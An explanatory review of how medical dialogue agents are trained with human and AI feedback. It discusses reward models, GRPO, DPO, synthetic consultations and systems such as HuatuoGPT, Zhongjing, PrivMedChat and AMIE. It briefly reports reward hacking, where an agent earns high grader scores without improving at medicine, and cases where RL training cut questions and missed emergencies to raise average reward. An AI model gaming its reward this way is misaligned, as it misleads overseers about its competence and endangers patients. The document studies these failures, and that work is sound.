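# Reinforcement learning from human and AI feedback in medical dialogue agents, and the risks of AI-generated training dialogues

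## How medical dialogue models are trained

Medical dialogue agents are language models that question a patient, suggest what may be wrong and advise on what to do next. A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, by assigning a probability to every possible next token. Developers first train the model on a very large body of general text, then train it to imitate example consultations. They usually follow this with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts consultations itself, each attempt receives a score called the reward, and training reinforces the high-scoring attempts. The reward may come from doctors, users or another model. The patient in these consultations is very often a model too.

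### Why a consultation is harder to train for than an exam question

An exam question gives all the findings in one paragraph and requires one answer, whereas in a consultation the facts come out over many turns, some only if the doctor asks. *ResidencyRL* (Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a simulated 33-year-old woman with swollen lips, which she thinks are due to an allergy. The cause is lisinopril, a blood pressure drug she started taking two weeks earlier, and the swelling can spread to her airway. When the doctor asks about her medicines, she answers "a blood pressure pill", and she gives its name only if the doctor asks for it.

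A medical dialogue agent that leaves out one necessary question can conduct a polite, orderly consultation and still end with mistaken advice about allergies. A grader without the case file would have little to mark as wrong, because every line that does appear in the transcript may be reasonable.

Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, divide the task into what to ask, when to stop asking and what to do then. A single score at the end of the conversation covers all three decisions and does not show which question made the difference. One remedy is to reward questions individually. *ATPO* (2026), a paper on training for multi-turn medical dialogue, describes a system called ProMed that values each question with a measure from cooperative game theory. Murphy and Saenz rewarded their agent for each answer that narrowed the uncertainty about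 the patient's condition. In simulated chest and abdominal cases of moderate severity, they counted how often at least one of twelve attempts came close to the best possible result. The extra reward raised that share from 38% to 67%. The agent still asked only about two questions per case, while the optimal procedure asked nearly four.

### From example consultations to a reward

The standard training sequence has three stages: supervised fine-tuning on examples, training a reward model on comparisons, and reinforcement learning against that reward model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes this sequence. Medical developers have adopted it. In *PrivMedChat*, Bhujel (2026) applies all three stages to dialogues between doctors and patients.

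Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce example responses. For a conversation so far, x, and a doctor's reply made of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, up to y_T, training minimises

loss = −(1/T) · [log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + … ]

where π is the probability that the model gives to each token. A token to which the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum in the loss, and one at 0.9 adds 0.11. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which compares several training methods in one framework, gives every token of an example the same weight here. So the greeting pulls on the model as hard, word for word, as the question about the name of the pill.

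Someone has to write all those examples. People often find it easier to judge which of two replies is better, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, point out, and the second stage makes use of this. Labellers compare replies to the same prompt, and developers train a reward model on the comparisons. It takes a prompt and a reply and returns a number, r. The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula for paired comparisons, in which only the gap between two scores counts:

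P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two replies with equal scores each have a 50% predicted chance of being preferred. The higher-scoring reply has a 73% predicted chance if the scores differ by 1, and 95% if they differ by 3. The loss for each comparison is −log P(preferred reply beats rejected reply), so it is 0.31 when the preferred reply scores 1 point higher and 1.31 when it scores 1 point lower.

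The reward model's predictions depend only on the differences between scores for replies to the same patient, so adding ten points to every one of those scores would not change them. A high score therefore means that a reply is rated better than the alternatives for that patient, and there is no score above which advice is safe. The comparisons are also noisy. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so a different labeller might have reversed more than a quarter of the judgements.

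In the third stage the model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the model towards what scores well. The objective includes a brake:

maximise the average of r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

Here π₀ is the starting model, normally the one produced by supervised fine-tuning. The log term, averaged over replies, is the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model has moved from π₀, and β sets the size of the penalty. With β at 0.1, a reply that training has made ten times as likely loses 0.23 points. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only on replies like those it learned from, and because without it the trained model may also produce only a few high-scoring answers. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), a paper on mathematical reasoning, omits the penalty to encourage exploration.

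The ideal solution of this objective multiplies each reply's starting probability by e^(r/β), up to a common factor. A question with a starting probability of zero therefore stays at zero, however useful it would be. A question that the model almost never asks will rarely appear among the attempts that training could reward. Omissions in the example consultations can therefore persist after reinforcement learning.

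Developers can use several algorithms to optimise the model. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), keeps each update small by removing the incentive to change an output's probability beyond a set ratio. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), from Rafailov and colleagues, skips the separate reward model and trains directly on preference pairs, raising the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one.

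Most of the recent clinical systems with reinforcement learning that Liévin and colleagues list use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. PPO in its usual form needs a second model to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO instead has the agent attempt the same case several times and compares the attempts with each other:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

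Suppose four attempts at the swollen-lips case score 2, 1, 1 and 0. The mean is 1 and the standard deviation is about 0.71, so the advantages are about 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. (Software that uses the sample standard deviation gives ±1.22 instead of ±1.41.) The update makes the first attempt more likely and the last less likely. With one score per consultation, every token in an attempt receives the same advantage, so a wasted question in the best attempt gets as much credit as the decisive one.

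Scores of −1, −2, −2 and −3 would produce the same four advantages, so GRPO reinforces the least bad of four bad consultations as strongly as the best of four good ones. If the model doesn't ask for the name of the pill in any of its attempts, GRPO reinforces whichever attempt did best on some other point. If all four score the same, the case has no effect on training. For this reason, *Reasoning Curriculum* keeps only groups that contain both a correct and an incorrect attempt.

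### Human feedback and AI feedback

Human feedback consists of people's ratings or rankings, which developers turn into a reward. In medicine, doctors are the obvious raters, but their time is expensive. Bhujel avoided this expense by using real doctors' replies from a collection of medical dialogues as the preferred answers. A general-purpose model wrote the rejected answers, under instructions to respond as a non-expert and avoid discussing possible diagnoses in detail. This produces roughly 10,000 to 50,000 pairs without any labeling by doctors. A reward model trained on such pairs can learn to distinguish a doctor's answer from a vague one. It gets much less training in distinguishing a safe answer from a dangerous one that sounds as if a doctor wrote it, which is harder and more important.

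AI feedback puts a model in the judge's place. Rafailov and colleagues mention early work in which a model produced the preference data on harmlessness and people contributed only a written rubric. For medical dialogue, AI feedback comes in three forms:

- A critic comments on a finished simulated consultation, and the doctor agent plays it again with the comments at hand. Improved versions can then serve as examples for supervised fine-tuning, as in AMIE, Google's research system for clinical conversations.
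- A model ranks several replies to the same patient, and developers use its rankings as they would a labeller's.
- A judge model grades the consultation against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, and the grade itself becomes the reward. A rubric for the swollen lips might give five points for asking which pill the patient takes, five for sending her to an emergency department and one for plain language.

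Murphy and Saenz warn that feedback from a model is still a learned judgement and can reflect that model's biases. An agent can also learn to earn high scores from a grader without getting better at medicine, a failure known as reward hacking.

### Why developers generate dialogues

Medical dialogue models can be trained on real consultations, but these contain some of the most private information people have. Bhujel notes that a model can memorise its training records, and that an unusual combination of symptoms may identify a patient even after names are removed. His own tests found little leakage, even from models trained without privacy protection. Attacks that tried to tell whether a record had been in the training data did barely better than chance, and none recovered any of 25 planted strings. Bhujel attributes this to short, light training and does not take it as evidence that ordinary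 fine-tuning is private.

Developers also use AI-generated dialogues because a model can write a thousand consultations in the time a doctor needs for a few. It can also write as many dialogues about rare conditions as developers want. Liévin and colleagues argue that an agent trained only on common presentations will be unprepared for unusual ones, where a wrong diagnosis does the most damage.

In their pipeline, a program picks a patient's age, background, temperament and complaint. A model then writes the case file, with symptoms, history, medicines, the true diagnosis and in some cases a fact that the patient must hold back until the doctor asks. Another model call checks the file for contradictions, such as a diagnosis impossible at the patient's age, and accepts, corrects or rejects it. Finally, the program removes near-duplicates. Developers can have models use these files to write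 whole dialogues for supervised fine-tuning, or to play the patient live while the agent practises. The check catches only errors that the checking model recognises, so a false claim will pass if the writing and checking models both treat it as true.

### What counts as clinical safety

Safety is hard to define in general, so it helps to focus on what researchers can count. A missed red flag is a failure to ask about, or act on, a symptom or fact that points to a dangerous condition, such as trouble breathing in a patient with swollen lips. Under-triage is advising less urgent care than the case requires, such as a routine appointment next week for someone who needs emergency care now. Contraindicated advice recommends something that the patient's condition or medicines rule out, such as an opioid for a person with a history of addiction. Researchers can count these three errors in invented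 cases because the case file contains the right answer. The fourth measure is harm to patients, meaning injury, deterioration or death that better advice would have prevented. Measuring it requires real patients and someone to follow up with them.

Medical schools have long used the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE) to test how candidates conduct consultations. Candidates move through a series of timed stations. At many of them, an actor plays a patient from a written case, in the same way for every candidate, and an examiner marks the consultation on a checklist or scale. Researchers have adopted the format to compare agents with doctors. Some tests with no human participants are also called OSCEs. In the AMIE Mx benchmark, which Liévin and colleagues describe as an OSCE, a simulated patient replaces the actor, and in their study a judge model replaced the examiner.

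A test result therefore means little unless readers know who played the patient, who graded the agent, and which people or cases the developers tested it on. A simulated patient that gives every fact without being asked makes history-taking easy. A judge model that also supplied the training reward will miss the same errors in the test as it did in training. New cases from the training generator are the weakest check, other researchers' cases and patient actors are stronger, and real patients are the strongest. Liévin and colleagues tested their agent on new cases from their own generator, using their training rubric, and acknowledge that the results mainly confirm that the agent learned to optimise its training signals.

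### Average reward and rare errors

Reinforcement learning maximises average reward, in which rare events have little weight. Suppose one simulated case in a hundred is an emergency, and missing it lowers the reward by 3 points. If an agent begins to miss every emergency, this lowers its average reward by 0.03 points. But if the same change in behaviour adds 0.05 points in each of the other 99 cases, perhaps because the agent has become brisker, the average rises overall, and training will favour the change.

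Murphy and Saenz trained a small medical model with plain GRPO in a simulator of chest and abdominal pain, where the reward is the value of the final action minus 0.03 for each question. They trained the model three times and tested it on 60 new cases. The average reward rose from 0.251 to 0.285, but the reward on high-risk cases fell from 0.160 to 0.098. The number of questions per case also fell, from 2.5 to 1.8. For one abdominal emergency, the best procedure was to obtain four findings and start emergency treatment, for a reward of 0.83. The trained model most often asked one question and admitted the patient to hospital, which still earned 0.17.

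Murphy and Saenz stress that this result is an illustration and hardly a measurement, because only two of the 60 cases were high-risk. The same pattern appeared in their repeat-prescription task, which had seven high-risk cases out of 60 and a single training run. There, GRPO raised a fine-tuned model's average reward from 0.318 to 0.431 but cut its reward on high-risk cases from 0.195 to 0.032.

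Problems can start in the supervised training examples, before any reinforcement learning begins. When Murphy and Saenz removed 70% of the high-risk examples from the supervised data, the model averaged a respectable 0.337 overall but scored −0.285 on the 14 high-risk cases out of 200. When they removed all the high-risk examples, the model never chose emergency treatment. Their simulator is simple, with yes-or-no findings and hand-set values, so it can be used to study training but not patients.

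A higher average grade can come with fewer serious errors. On 200 deliberately difficult simulated cases, the management grade of Liévin and colleagues' agent rose from 3.94 to 4.51 out of 5 after training, and its rate of missed red flags fell from 45.5% to 31.5%. Its under-triage rate stayed about the same, at 4.0% before training and 4.5% after, which would not have been clear from the average grade alone.

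A high average score limits how common grave errors can be, provided that the grader catches every one. If the maximum score is 3 and a grave error always brings the score down to 0 or less, an average of 2.5 means that at most 17% of cases contain grave errors, and an average of 2.7 means at most 10%. But the rate could still rise from 1% to 8% while the average increased from 2.5 to 2.7. Guaranteeing a rate below one in 1,000 would require an average above 2.997, which is hardly realistic for an agent that also loses points for clumsy phrasing.

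The alternative is to count errors on dangerous cases directly, which requires many cases. If an agent handles two emergencies without error, its true failure rate in emergencies could still be up to 78%, at the usual 95% confidence level. That upper limit falls to about 1.5% after 200 cases without an error, and to 0.1% after about 3,000. These limits apply only to the kind of patient that the simulator produces.

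## Doctor and model preferences in HuatuoGPT and Zhongjing

HuatuoGPT and Zhongjing, two Chinese research systems from 2023, were among the first medical chat models trained on preferences. Both teams started from small open models, of 7 and 13 billion parameters, and compared their systems with the ChatGPT of that spring, so their scores are now outdated. The HuatuoGPT team used a language model to judge replies, while the Zhongjing team used medically trained people, and developers still face that choice.

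### HuatuoGPT: ChatGPT's manner and doctors' questions

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *HuatuoGPT, towards Taming Language Model to Be a Doctor*, wanted a model that would question and diagnose like a doctor and explain as patiently as ChatGPT. In their view ChatGPT wrote full, well-organised answers but hardly ever asked the patient anything, and it declined to diagnose. Doctors asked questions and committed themselves to a diagnosis, but they wrote in a hurry, and their replies were short and sometimes incoherent. The team therefore mixed the two sources for supervised fine-tuning:

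| Examples | Written by ChatGPT | From doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Single questions and answers | 61,400 | 69,768 |
| Conversations | 68,888 | 25,986 |

ChatGPT wrote 73% of the conversations. One copy played the doctor and another the patient, working from a real case that included the diagnosis. In one published example, the patient reports three days of fever and then a rash. The "doctor" suggests roseola, an illness of small children, without asking the patient's age. A model that already has the diagnosis can give it without asking such questions. Language models also polished the real conversations, so the data from doctors contains some machine-written text too.

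For the preference stage, Zhang and colleagues had the fine-tuned model write several replies to each real question or conversation. A language model such as ChatGPT scored the replies for informativeness, coherence, fit with human preferences and agreement with the real doctor's diagnosis. The team trained a reward model on pairs of these scored replies, then ran reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

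Giving the scorer the doctor's diagnosis was a sensible precaution, since it no longer had to make its own. But the scoring then relied on the doctor being right. In the paper's example of a good doctor's consultation, a patient has had lower abdominal pain since the night before, has vomited, and ate crayfish. The doctor names gastroenteritis as the likely cause and blames snail noodles, which the patient never mentioned. Appendicitis can begin in the same way, but the doctor never asks which side the pain is on. The doctor does ask about fever, but doesn't ask again when the patient mentions only vomiting.

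The team tested HuatuoGPT on 100 single questions and on 100 patient cases in which ChatGPT played the patient. ChatGPT had also written most of the training conversations, so the test patients probably behaved much like the training patients. GPT-4 gave HuatuoGPT 8.42 and ChatGPT 7.85 for the conversations, but the two were almost level on the single questions (7.73 and 7.64). Doctors preferred HuatuoGPT to ChatGPT in 52% of the single questions and in 58% of 50 conversations. With so few conversations, the true share could be between 44% and 71%. Against GPT-4, HuatuoGPT won only 10.5% of the single questions.

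Zhang and colleagues also report that the model asked follow-up questions only after the AI feedback stage. They base this on a comparison of sample replies and give no count.

### Zhongjing: six annotators and nine criteria

Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) collected about 70,000 real multi-turn dialogues from 14 medical departments for *Zhongjing*. They kept the patients' messages as written but used GPT-3.5 to rewrite the doctors' replies in a uniform, friendly style and to expand some very short exchanges, so these "authentic" dialogues are partly synthetic too. They also used a database of linked medical facts to help filter out poor dialogues. In the fine-tuning data, single-turn examples still outnumbered multi-turn ones by about seven to one.

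Six annotators, all medical postgraduates or practising doctors, then ranked four of the model's answers to each question. They worked through 20,000 items, half from the training set and half new. If two annotators disagreed, another medical expert decided. They applied nine criteria in strict order of priority: accuracy, safety, ethics, comprehension, clarity, initiative, coherence, consistency and warm tone. A warm tone therefore could not make up for a false statement. Initiative, which means asking the patient for missing information, ranked below clarity, so annotators placed a clear answer above one that asked a necessary question.

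Each ranking of four answers yields six pairs for the reward-model loss described earlier. Yang and colleagues noticed that a ranking has a top answer even when all four are wrong, so for questions beyond the model's ability, they replaced the wrong answers by hand with responses such as "I'm sorry, I don't know". They then optimised the model with PPO.

Zhongjing's developers compared the models' replies to the same questions, taken from 1,000 unseen dialogues and a single-turn dataset, so no patient reacted to anything a model asked. Medical experts judged safety, and GPT-4 judged professionalism and fluency. Zhongjing beat HuatuoGPT on all three and roughly matched ChatGPT in most comparisons, but was behind it on safety. The preference stage made replies safer and longer but changed their professionalism and fluency little. The extra length may come from the warm-tone criterion, which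 rules out "overly brief" language.

### Preferences from rules about the consultation

In *Integrating Physician Diagnostic Logic into Large Language Models*, Dou, Jin and colleagues (2024) were concerned that medical models do things in the wrong order, such as proposing treatment before assessing the patient. They drew a flowchart of an outpatient consultation and turned it into six rules. The doctor should check the patient's condition before diagnosing, name the disease or the tests needed, set out the treatment options, explain the advice, answer questions without evasion and actively seek information.

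A small model, trained on 1,800 annotated examples, scored conversations from 0 to 2 on each rule. The scores were weighted to enforce the order of the rules, so a clear diagnosis earned the full 2 points if the doctor had checked the patient's condition first, and only 0.2 if not.

The team paired a real doctor's reply with an alternative from ChatGPT and scored each together with the turns that followed it, giving later turns less weight. They treated the higher-scoring reply as preferred, and used about 2,000 such pairs to train two fine-tuned models with DPO.

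The evaluation used 72 cases from a textbook on clinical examinations. GPT-4 played the patient, with instructions to volunteer nothing, and each consultation was limited to five exchanges. Two doctors marked the transcripts against a checklist. The better model's rate of correct diagnosis rose from 39.1% to 56.7%, a gain of 17.6 percentage points (given as "17.6%" in the paper's abstract), or 45% in relative terms. The design is stronger than HuatuoGPT's because the doctors and their checklist had no part in the training reward. But 72 cases are few, and the model still missed more than four diagnoses in ten.

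None of the six rules concerns whether the diagnosis is right. Training on them evidently led the model to collect more evidence and commit to a diagnosis, which it drew from what it had already learned. Looking ahead also helped, as diagnostic accuracy was lower, at 47.7%, when Dou and colleagues scored only the immediate reply.

They contrast their gain with one of only 2.2 points from ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, but that figure comes from another team's model, DISC-MedLLM, so the comparison is not controlled. DISC-MedLLM uncovered as many key symptoms as the rule-trained model (24.8% against 24.1%) but gave no diagnosis in about a fifth of the cases. A follow-up, *Exploring LLM-based Data Annotation Strategies for Medical Dialogue Preference Alignment* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), left those cases out, and the gap shrank to 54.1% against 56.6%, so most of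 the rule-trained model's advantage came from naming a disease more often.

DISC-MedLLM probably should not have held back in these cases, since the rule-trained model did about as well on them as on the rest. However, the checklist gives no credit for declining and no extra penalty for a confident wrong diagnosis, so a developer who optimised for this test would learn to discourage caution.

### Three ways for GPT-4 to label preferences

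The follow-up's main purpose was to find out how well a model can replace doctors as the ranker. Dou and colleagues had GPT-4 label the same kind of pairs in three ways:

- In plain ranking, GPT-4 saw both replies and chose the better one.
- In rule-based ranking, it scored them against the six rules.
- In plan-based ranking, it first drew up a plan for the consultation from the patient's complaint, then judged which reply served the next step. About 60% of pairs ended in a tie, usually because neither reply fitted the plan. GPT-4 then wrote a better reply, which became the preferred one.

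The test was again the 72 cases with GPT-4 as the patient, marked by hand:

| Training | Key symptoms found | Key tests recommended | Correct diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 10.8% | 26.3% | 39.1% |
| Plain ranking | 6.6% | 42.2% | 44.2% |
| Rule-based ranking | 24.1% | 41.1% | 56.7% |
| Plan-based ranking | 32.1% | 58.6% | 67.5% |

Plain ranking made the model worse at finding symptoms, even though its diagnoses improved a little. GPT-4 tended to rank ChatGPT's replies higher, and those replies seldom ask the patient questions. This seems to conflict with the report that AI feedback made HuatuoGPT ask more questions. One possible reason for the difference is that HuatuoGPT's scorer compared only HuatuoGPT's own replies and was given the doctor's diagnosis, but nobody has tested this.

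Part of the success of plan-based ranking came from new replies that GPT-4 supplied for the model to imitate. When the team trained on those replies alone, the model found 54.5% of key symptoms but became worse at answering direct questions. Adding plain rankings back produced the compromise in the table.

### What a preference between two replies can teach

A preference label records which reply the ranker liked better, but not why. Over thousands of pairs, the model learns whatever the preferred replies have in common. From the text alone, a ranker can judge tone, length, the order of questions and how readily the model refuses, without knowing what is wrong with the patient. These traits also recur from case to case, which is why 2,000 pairs were enough to change how a model runs a consultation.

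A correct diagnosis is harder to teach in this way because it depends on facts that differ from patient to patient, and the ranker has to know them. Yang and colleagues print several models' replies to a patient with a five-month rash who has been taking loratadine, an antihistamine. HuatuoGPT advised stopping it, saying that antihistamines might make the allergic reaction worse, and suggested cetirizine, which is another antihistamine. The reply is courteous and well organised, and it ends by recommending a doctor if things do not improve. A ranker who did not know that cetirizine is an antihistamine could easily have put the reply first. Yang and colleagues criticised the reply for recommending medicines before asking any questions, but did not mention the contradiction.

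When rankers cannot tell which diagnosis is right, they judge the responses by style, and the reward model learns to favor that style rather than correct diagnoses. Using doctors as rankers reduces this problem but does not eliminate it, because a doctor reading a transcript cannot examine the patient. Users who act as raters usually know less medicine than doctors.

### PrivMedChat: private training on real dialogues

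Bhujel's PrivMedChat (2026) uses no ranker because it always treats the doctor's reply as better than the model-written one. Bhujel discarded model-written replies that were very short, repetitive or refusals, and removed pairs whose replies were nearly identical in meaning. These filters make the contrast between the replies clearer, but they can also remove pairs in which a good answer and a dangerous one differ by a single detail.

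This scheme therefore depends on the doctors' replies being good. In one of the published test cases, a woman with newly diagnosed breast cancer asks whether to seek a second opinion. The "physician" lists symptoms of breast cancer and mentions having learned about it in special classes at the office. Another patient, with a slipped disc, has developed fever, a stiff back and numbness down one leg. Fever with back pain and new numbness is a red flag for a spinal infection. The physician blames a pinched nerve and recommends nerve-pain medicine and bed rest, while PrivMedChat recommends painkillers, muscle relaxants and a warm bath. Neither mentions the fever, yet the scheme would treat a physician's reply like this one as the preferred answer.

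The system's main contribution is differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one training example can affect the finished model. Let D and D′ be two training sets that differ in one example. For any set S of possible trained models, the method must satisfy

P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε · P(training on D′ gives a model in S) + δ

A smaller ε means stronger privacy. When ε is 1, one example can make an outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from a small allowance δ, which is 1 in 100,000 here. When ε is 7, the factor is about 1,100.

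To provide differential privacy, the software limits how much each example can change the model in a training step, then adds random noise to the combined change. Bhujel applies this procedure to supervised fine-tuning, the reward model and PPO, which needs it because its prompts come from the same dialogues. In the text, Bhujel adds up the ε of the three stages to get the total, but in his accounting table each stage has the full stated ε, so by his own rule a stated ε of 7 comes to 21. The guarantee applies to single examples, so a patient whose consultation supplied several of them has weaker protection.

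Privacy protection slightly lowered scores for similarity to the doctors' wording, and had a larger effect on PubMedQA, a test of yes, no or maybe questions about biomedical research. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the base model's accuracy from 55.4% to 64.2%, while the PrivMedChat versions scored between 53.6% and 55.2%. With ε at 7, the model was right on 95% of questions whose answer was "yes" and under 5% of those whose answer was "no". Three judge models nevertheless rated its replies above those of the non-private fine-tuned model, at 2.86 overall against 2.40. The non-private model had received no preference training, so the ratings do not isolate the effect of privacy.

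Developers who generate dialogues to protect patients either avoid real consultations or use them only as raw material. Differential privacy lets them train on what patients actually wrote, with a stated limit on what the model can reveal about any one example. Synthetic dialogues carry no such guarantee by themselves, and those built from real cases, like HuatuoGPT's, may retain details of those cases. However, differential privacy cannot distinguish a private detail from a rare but important clinical lesson. If only one consultation in the collection shows how a dangerous condition first appears, the noise added to protect that patient will also tend to prevent the model from learning the lesson.

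## Simulated consultations as training data in AMIE

In HuatuoGPT's simulated conversations, the model playing the doctor already had the diagnosis. Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) gives the diagnosis to the critic instead of the simulated doctor. *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (Tu, Palepu et al., 2024) describes the first version of AMIE and tests it against 20 primary care physicians. Nature published the study as *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann et al., 2025). The figures below come from the 2024 preprint.

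Google's team calls the method self-play, a term best known from programs that learn board games by reinforcement learning against themselves. But the team trained the first AMIE by supervised fine-tuning, without a reward or reward model. The training examples included dialogues revised after the critic's comments. The team first used reinforcement learning in a later version, built for follow-up visits.

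### From the name of a disease to a training dialogue

Tu and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2, a general-purpose Google model, on medical exam questions, summaries of hospital notes and 89,027 transcripts of real visits to American clinics. The transcripts were full of interruptions, slang and half-finished references, and covered only 168 conditions and reasons for a visit. Simulated dialogues let the team cover 5,230 conditions in tidy written language.

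The team's published example is carpal tunnel syndrome, in which pressure on a nerve in the wrist makes the hand numb. A condition goes through the pipeline like this:

1. A search engine retrieves 60 passages about the condition, 20 each on who gets it, what the symptoms are and how doctors manage it.
2. PaLM 2 answers yes or no to whether each passage is a good description, and the team drops the passages that fail.
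3. AMIE writes patient vignettes from the remaining passages. The one for carpal tunnel syndrome describes a 55-year-old data entry clerk with three months of numbness, tingling and pain in her right hand. She also has high blood pressure and an underactive thyroid.
4. AMIE plays the patient, the doctor and a moderator. The patient has the vignette. The doctor knows nothing about her and may ask at most two questions at a time. The moderator decides when the conversation is over.
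5. AMIE, now as the critic, comments on the conversation with the diagnosis in hand. The doctor starts again with the same patient, and can consult both the comments and the earlier conversation. There are two such rounds of revision.
6. The team adds the revised dialogue to the fine-tuning data, and the newly trained AMIE plays all the roles for the next batch.

Each batch contained four dialogues for each of 613 common conditions and two for each of 4,617 less common ones, or 11,686 in all. The less common conditions made up 79% of the dialogues. This gives the agent useful practice with conditions it might otherwise never encounter, but the mix is very different from what doctors see in their patients.

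For each dialogue, real or simulated, the team trained AMIE to reproduce about three of the doctor's turns and about three of the patient's, picked at random. A simulated dialogue has about 21 turns, so a decisive question from the doctor had a little over a one in four chance of selection. In a real transcript, with about 150 turns, the chance was nearer one in 25. The team also excluded any turn shorter than 30 characters. "Are you allergic to anything?" has 29, so it could appear earlier in a conversation used for training, but AMIE was never trained to ask it in those words.

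### What the critic changed, and what it missed

In the original carpal tunnel conversation, the doctor asks about weakness, neck pain, other conditions and medicines. The patient says she takes levothyroxine and lisinopril. The doctor diagnoses carpal tunnel syndrome and recommends a wrist splint, ibuprofen and changes to her workstation. The doctor also advises her to see a doctor in person if she is no better in four to six weeks, or if the weakness gets worse quickly.

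The critic approves of this and makes five suggestions, including early reassurance and a more exact question about the finger weakness. In the revised conversation, the doctor opens with the critic's reassuring sentence, word for word, and then asks which fingers are weak, although the patient has not yet mentioned any weakness. The doctor knows about it from the earlier attempt, which is not part of the training example. A model that imitates the revised dialogue therefore imitates a doctor with inside knowledge. That does no harm here, but in a harder case such a doctor could go straight to the decisive question and skip the questions a real doctor would need to ask first.

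The revision also loses information. The patient now says only that she takes medication for both conditions, and the doctor recommends ibuprofen without asking what the medication is. Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, and combined with lisinopril it can harm the kidneys. The advice about when to see a doctor in person is also missing. The critic did not object to ibuprofen in the original conversation, even though the patient named lisinopril there, and it did not mention that an underactive thyroid can itself cause carpal tunnel syndrome. Tu and colleagues point out that the critic also failed to notice that the main recommendation should have been an in-person examination. They present the dialogue as a single preliminary example from one round of feedback, so it does not show how common such omissions were.

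The critic's instructions partly explain this. The criteria are empathy, few repeated questions, natural and accurate replies that do not reveal that the doctor is a chatbot, and enough questions to identify at least two likely diagnoses. The doctor should then narrow these down towards the true diagnosis and offer the corresponding treatment. The instructions do not cover red flags, drug interactions or how urgently the patient needs care. A critic that has been given the diagnosis of carpal tunnel syndrome also has less reason to recommend ruling out something worse, though in this case it did suggest better questions about the patient's neck.

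### One model in every role

AMIE generated the patient profiles for its simulated consultations, played both patient and doctor, determined when each conversation should end, and critiqued the result. A patient played by the same model as the doctor probably describes symptoms in the terms the doctor expects.

The team instructed the patient agent to answer honestly. Real patients forget a medicine, play down their drinking or say they take tablets they stopped months ago. A doctor agent whose patients always tell the truth gets no practice in asking a second time. If the clerk with the numb hand is typical, it gets no practice with inarticulate patients either. In her first message, she says where the pain is, how long she has had it, when it is worse and what sets it off.

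The simulated dialogues are also short, averaging 21 turns against 150 in the real transcripts. The difference in content is smaller than the difference in turns, because people in a clinic exchange many very short remarks. Still, the simulated dialogues contain little of the wandering and backtracking in which a patient can mention something important by accident.

The moderator was instructed to end a conversation only when the doctor had given a diagnosis and a treatment plan and the patient had no more questions, or when one of them said goodbye. Tu and colleagues concede that such an ending may be unrealistic for some conditions, especially over text chat. The doctor's best response to the clerk might have been to say that the chat couldn't settle the problem and to ask him to have someone examine his hand, but AMIE's training examples tended to end with a diagnosis and a treatment plan.

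### AMIE against 20 primary care physicians

Tu and colleagues tested AMIE in an OSCE over text chat, with 149 cases from India, Canada and the UK. The 20 patient actors were medical students, residents and nurse practitioners. They played each case twice, once for AMIE and once for one of 20 physicians, in random order and without knowing which was which. Specialists with access to the answer key then graded both consultations.

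AMIE did better than the physicians on 28 of the specialists' 32 criteria and 24 of the actors' 26, with no significant difference on the others. Its list of possible diagnoses also included the right one more often. AMIE listed ten possibilities and the physicians about five on average, which helps AMIE in any comparison of the full lists. But it was also ahead when only the top diagnosis counted. The lead was significant in the consultations in Canada but not in those in India.

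The four criteria on which the specialists found no significant difference are closely related to safety. They concern whether the doctor:

- correctly judged the need for a video or in-person consultation
- avoided inappropriate treatments
- gave appropriate advice about follow-up
- avoided making things up

AMIE scored higher for the management plan as a whole. That rating takes into account whether emergencies were sent to hospital, but it also covers many other things, and the study has no separate count of missed red flags. Even if AMIE had missed none in 149 cases, its true failure rate could still be up to 2%.

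To find out where AMIE's diagnostic lead came from, the team had AMIE diagnose the patients from the physicians' transcripts instead of its own, and used Med-PaLM 2, another Google model, to grade the diagnoses. AMIE did about equally well with either set of transcripts, and better than the physicians had done from their own conversations. The actors playing the patients had also written similar amounts to AMIE and to the physicians. Tu and colleagues conclude that AMIE gathered information about as well as the physicians and interpreted it better.

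In one published case, a 45-year-old woman had chest pain. The physician learned that walking made the pain worse and rest relieved it, a pattern typical of angina that AMIE never asked about. The physician ranked a heart problem as the most likely diagnosis, but told her to go to an emergency room if the pain came back. AMIE had gathered less history, but told her to get an immediate examination with an ECG and blood tests. The answer key listed angina or a type of heart attack as the probable diagnosis, so the physician had under-triaged her.

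The finding about gathering information is weaker than the one about interpreting it. When AMIE asked the woman to describe her pain, she said it felt like a heavy weight on her chest and spread down her left arm, an answer almost any questioner would have obtained. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that the actors may have described their symptoms with more structure and clinical detail than most patients would. If patients volunteer the important facts, skilled and mediocre questioners will end up with similar transcripts, and swapping the transcripts won't reveal the difference in skill. Later work with real patients would need to test whether AMIE can get the facts from a confused or reticent person.

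The format favoured AMIE in other ways. It had been trained for text chat, while the physicians had two practice consultations in a medium that few of them use to take a history. AMIE also wrote much longer replies, which may have seemed more caring, and its distinctive style made the blinding imperfect.

### What the critic contributed

The only direct test of the critic compared 1,142 simulated dialogues about common conditions before and after one round of revision. On average, the revised dialogues scored higher on all four criteria: addressing patients' concerns, checking their understanding, showing empathy and looking after their welfare.

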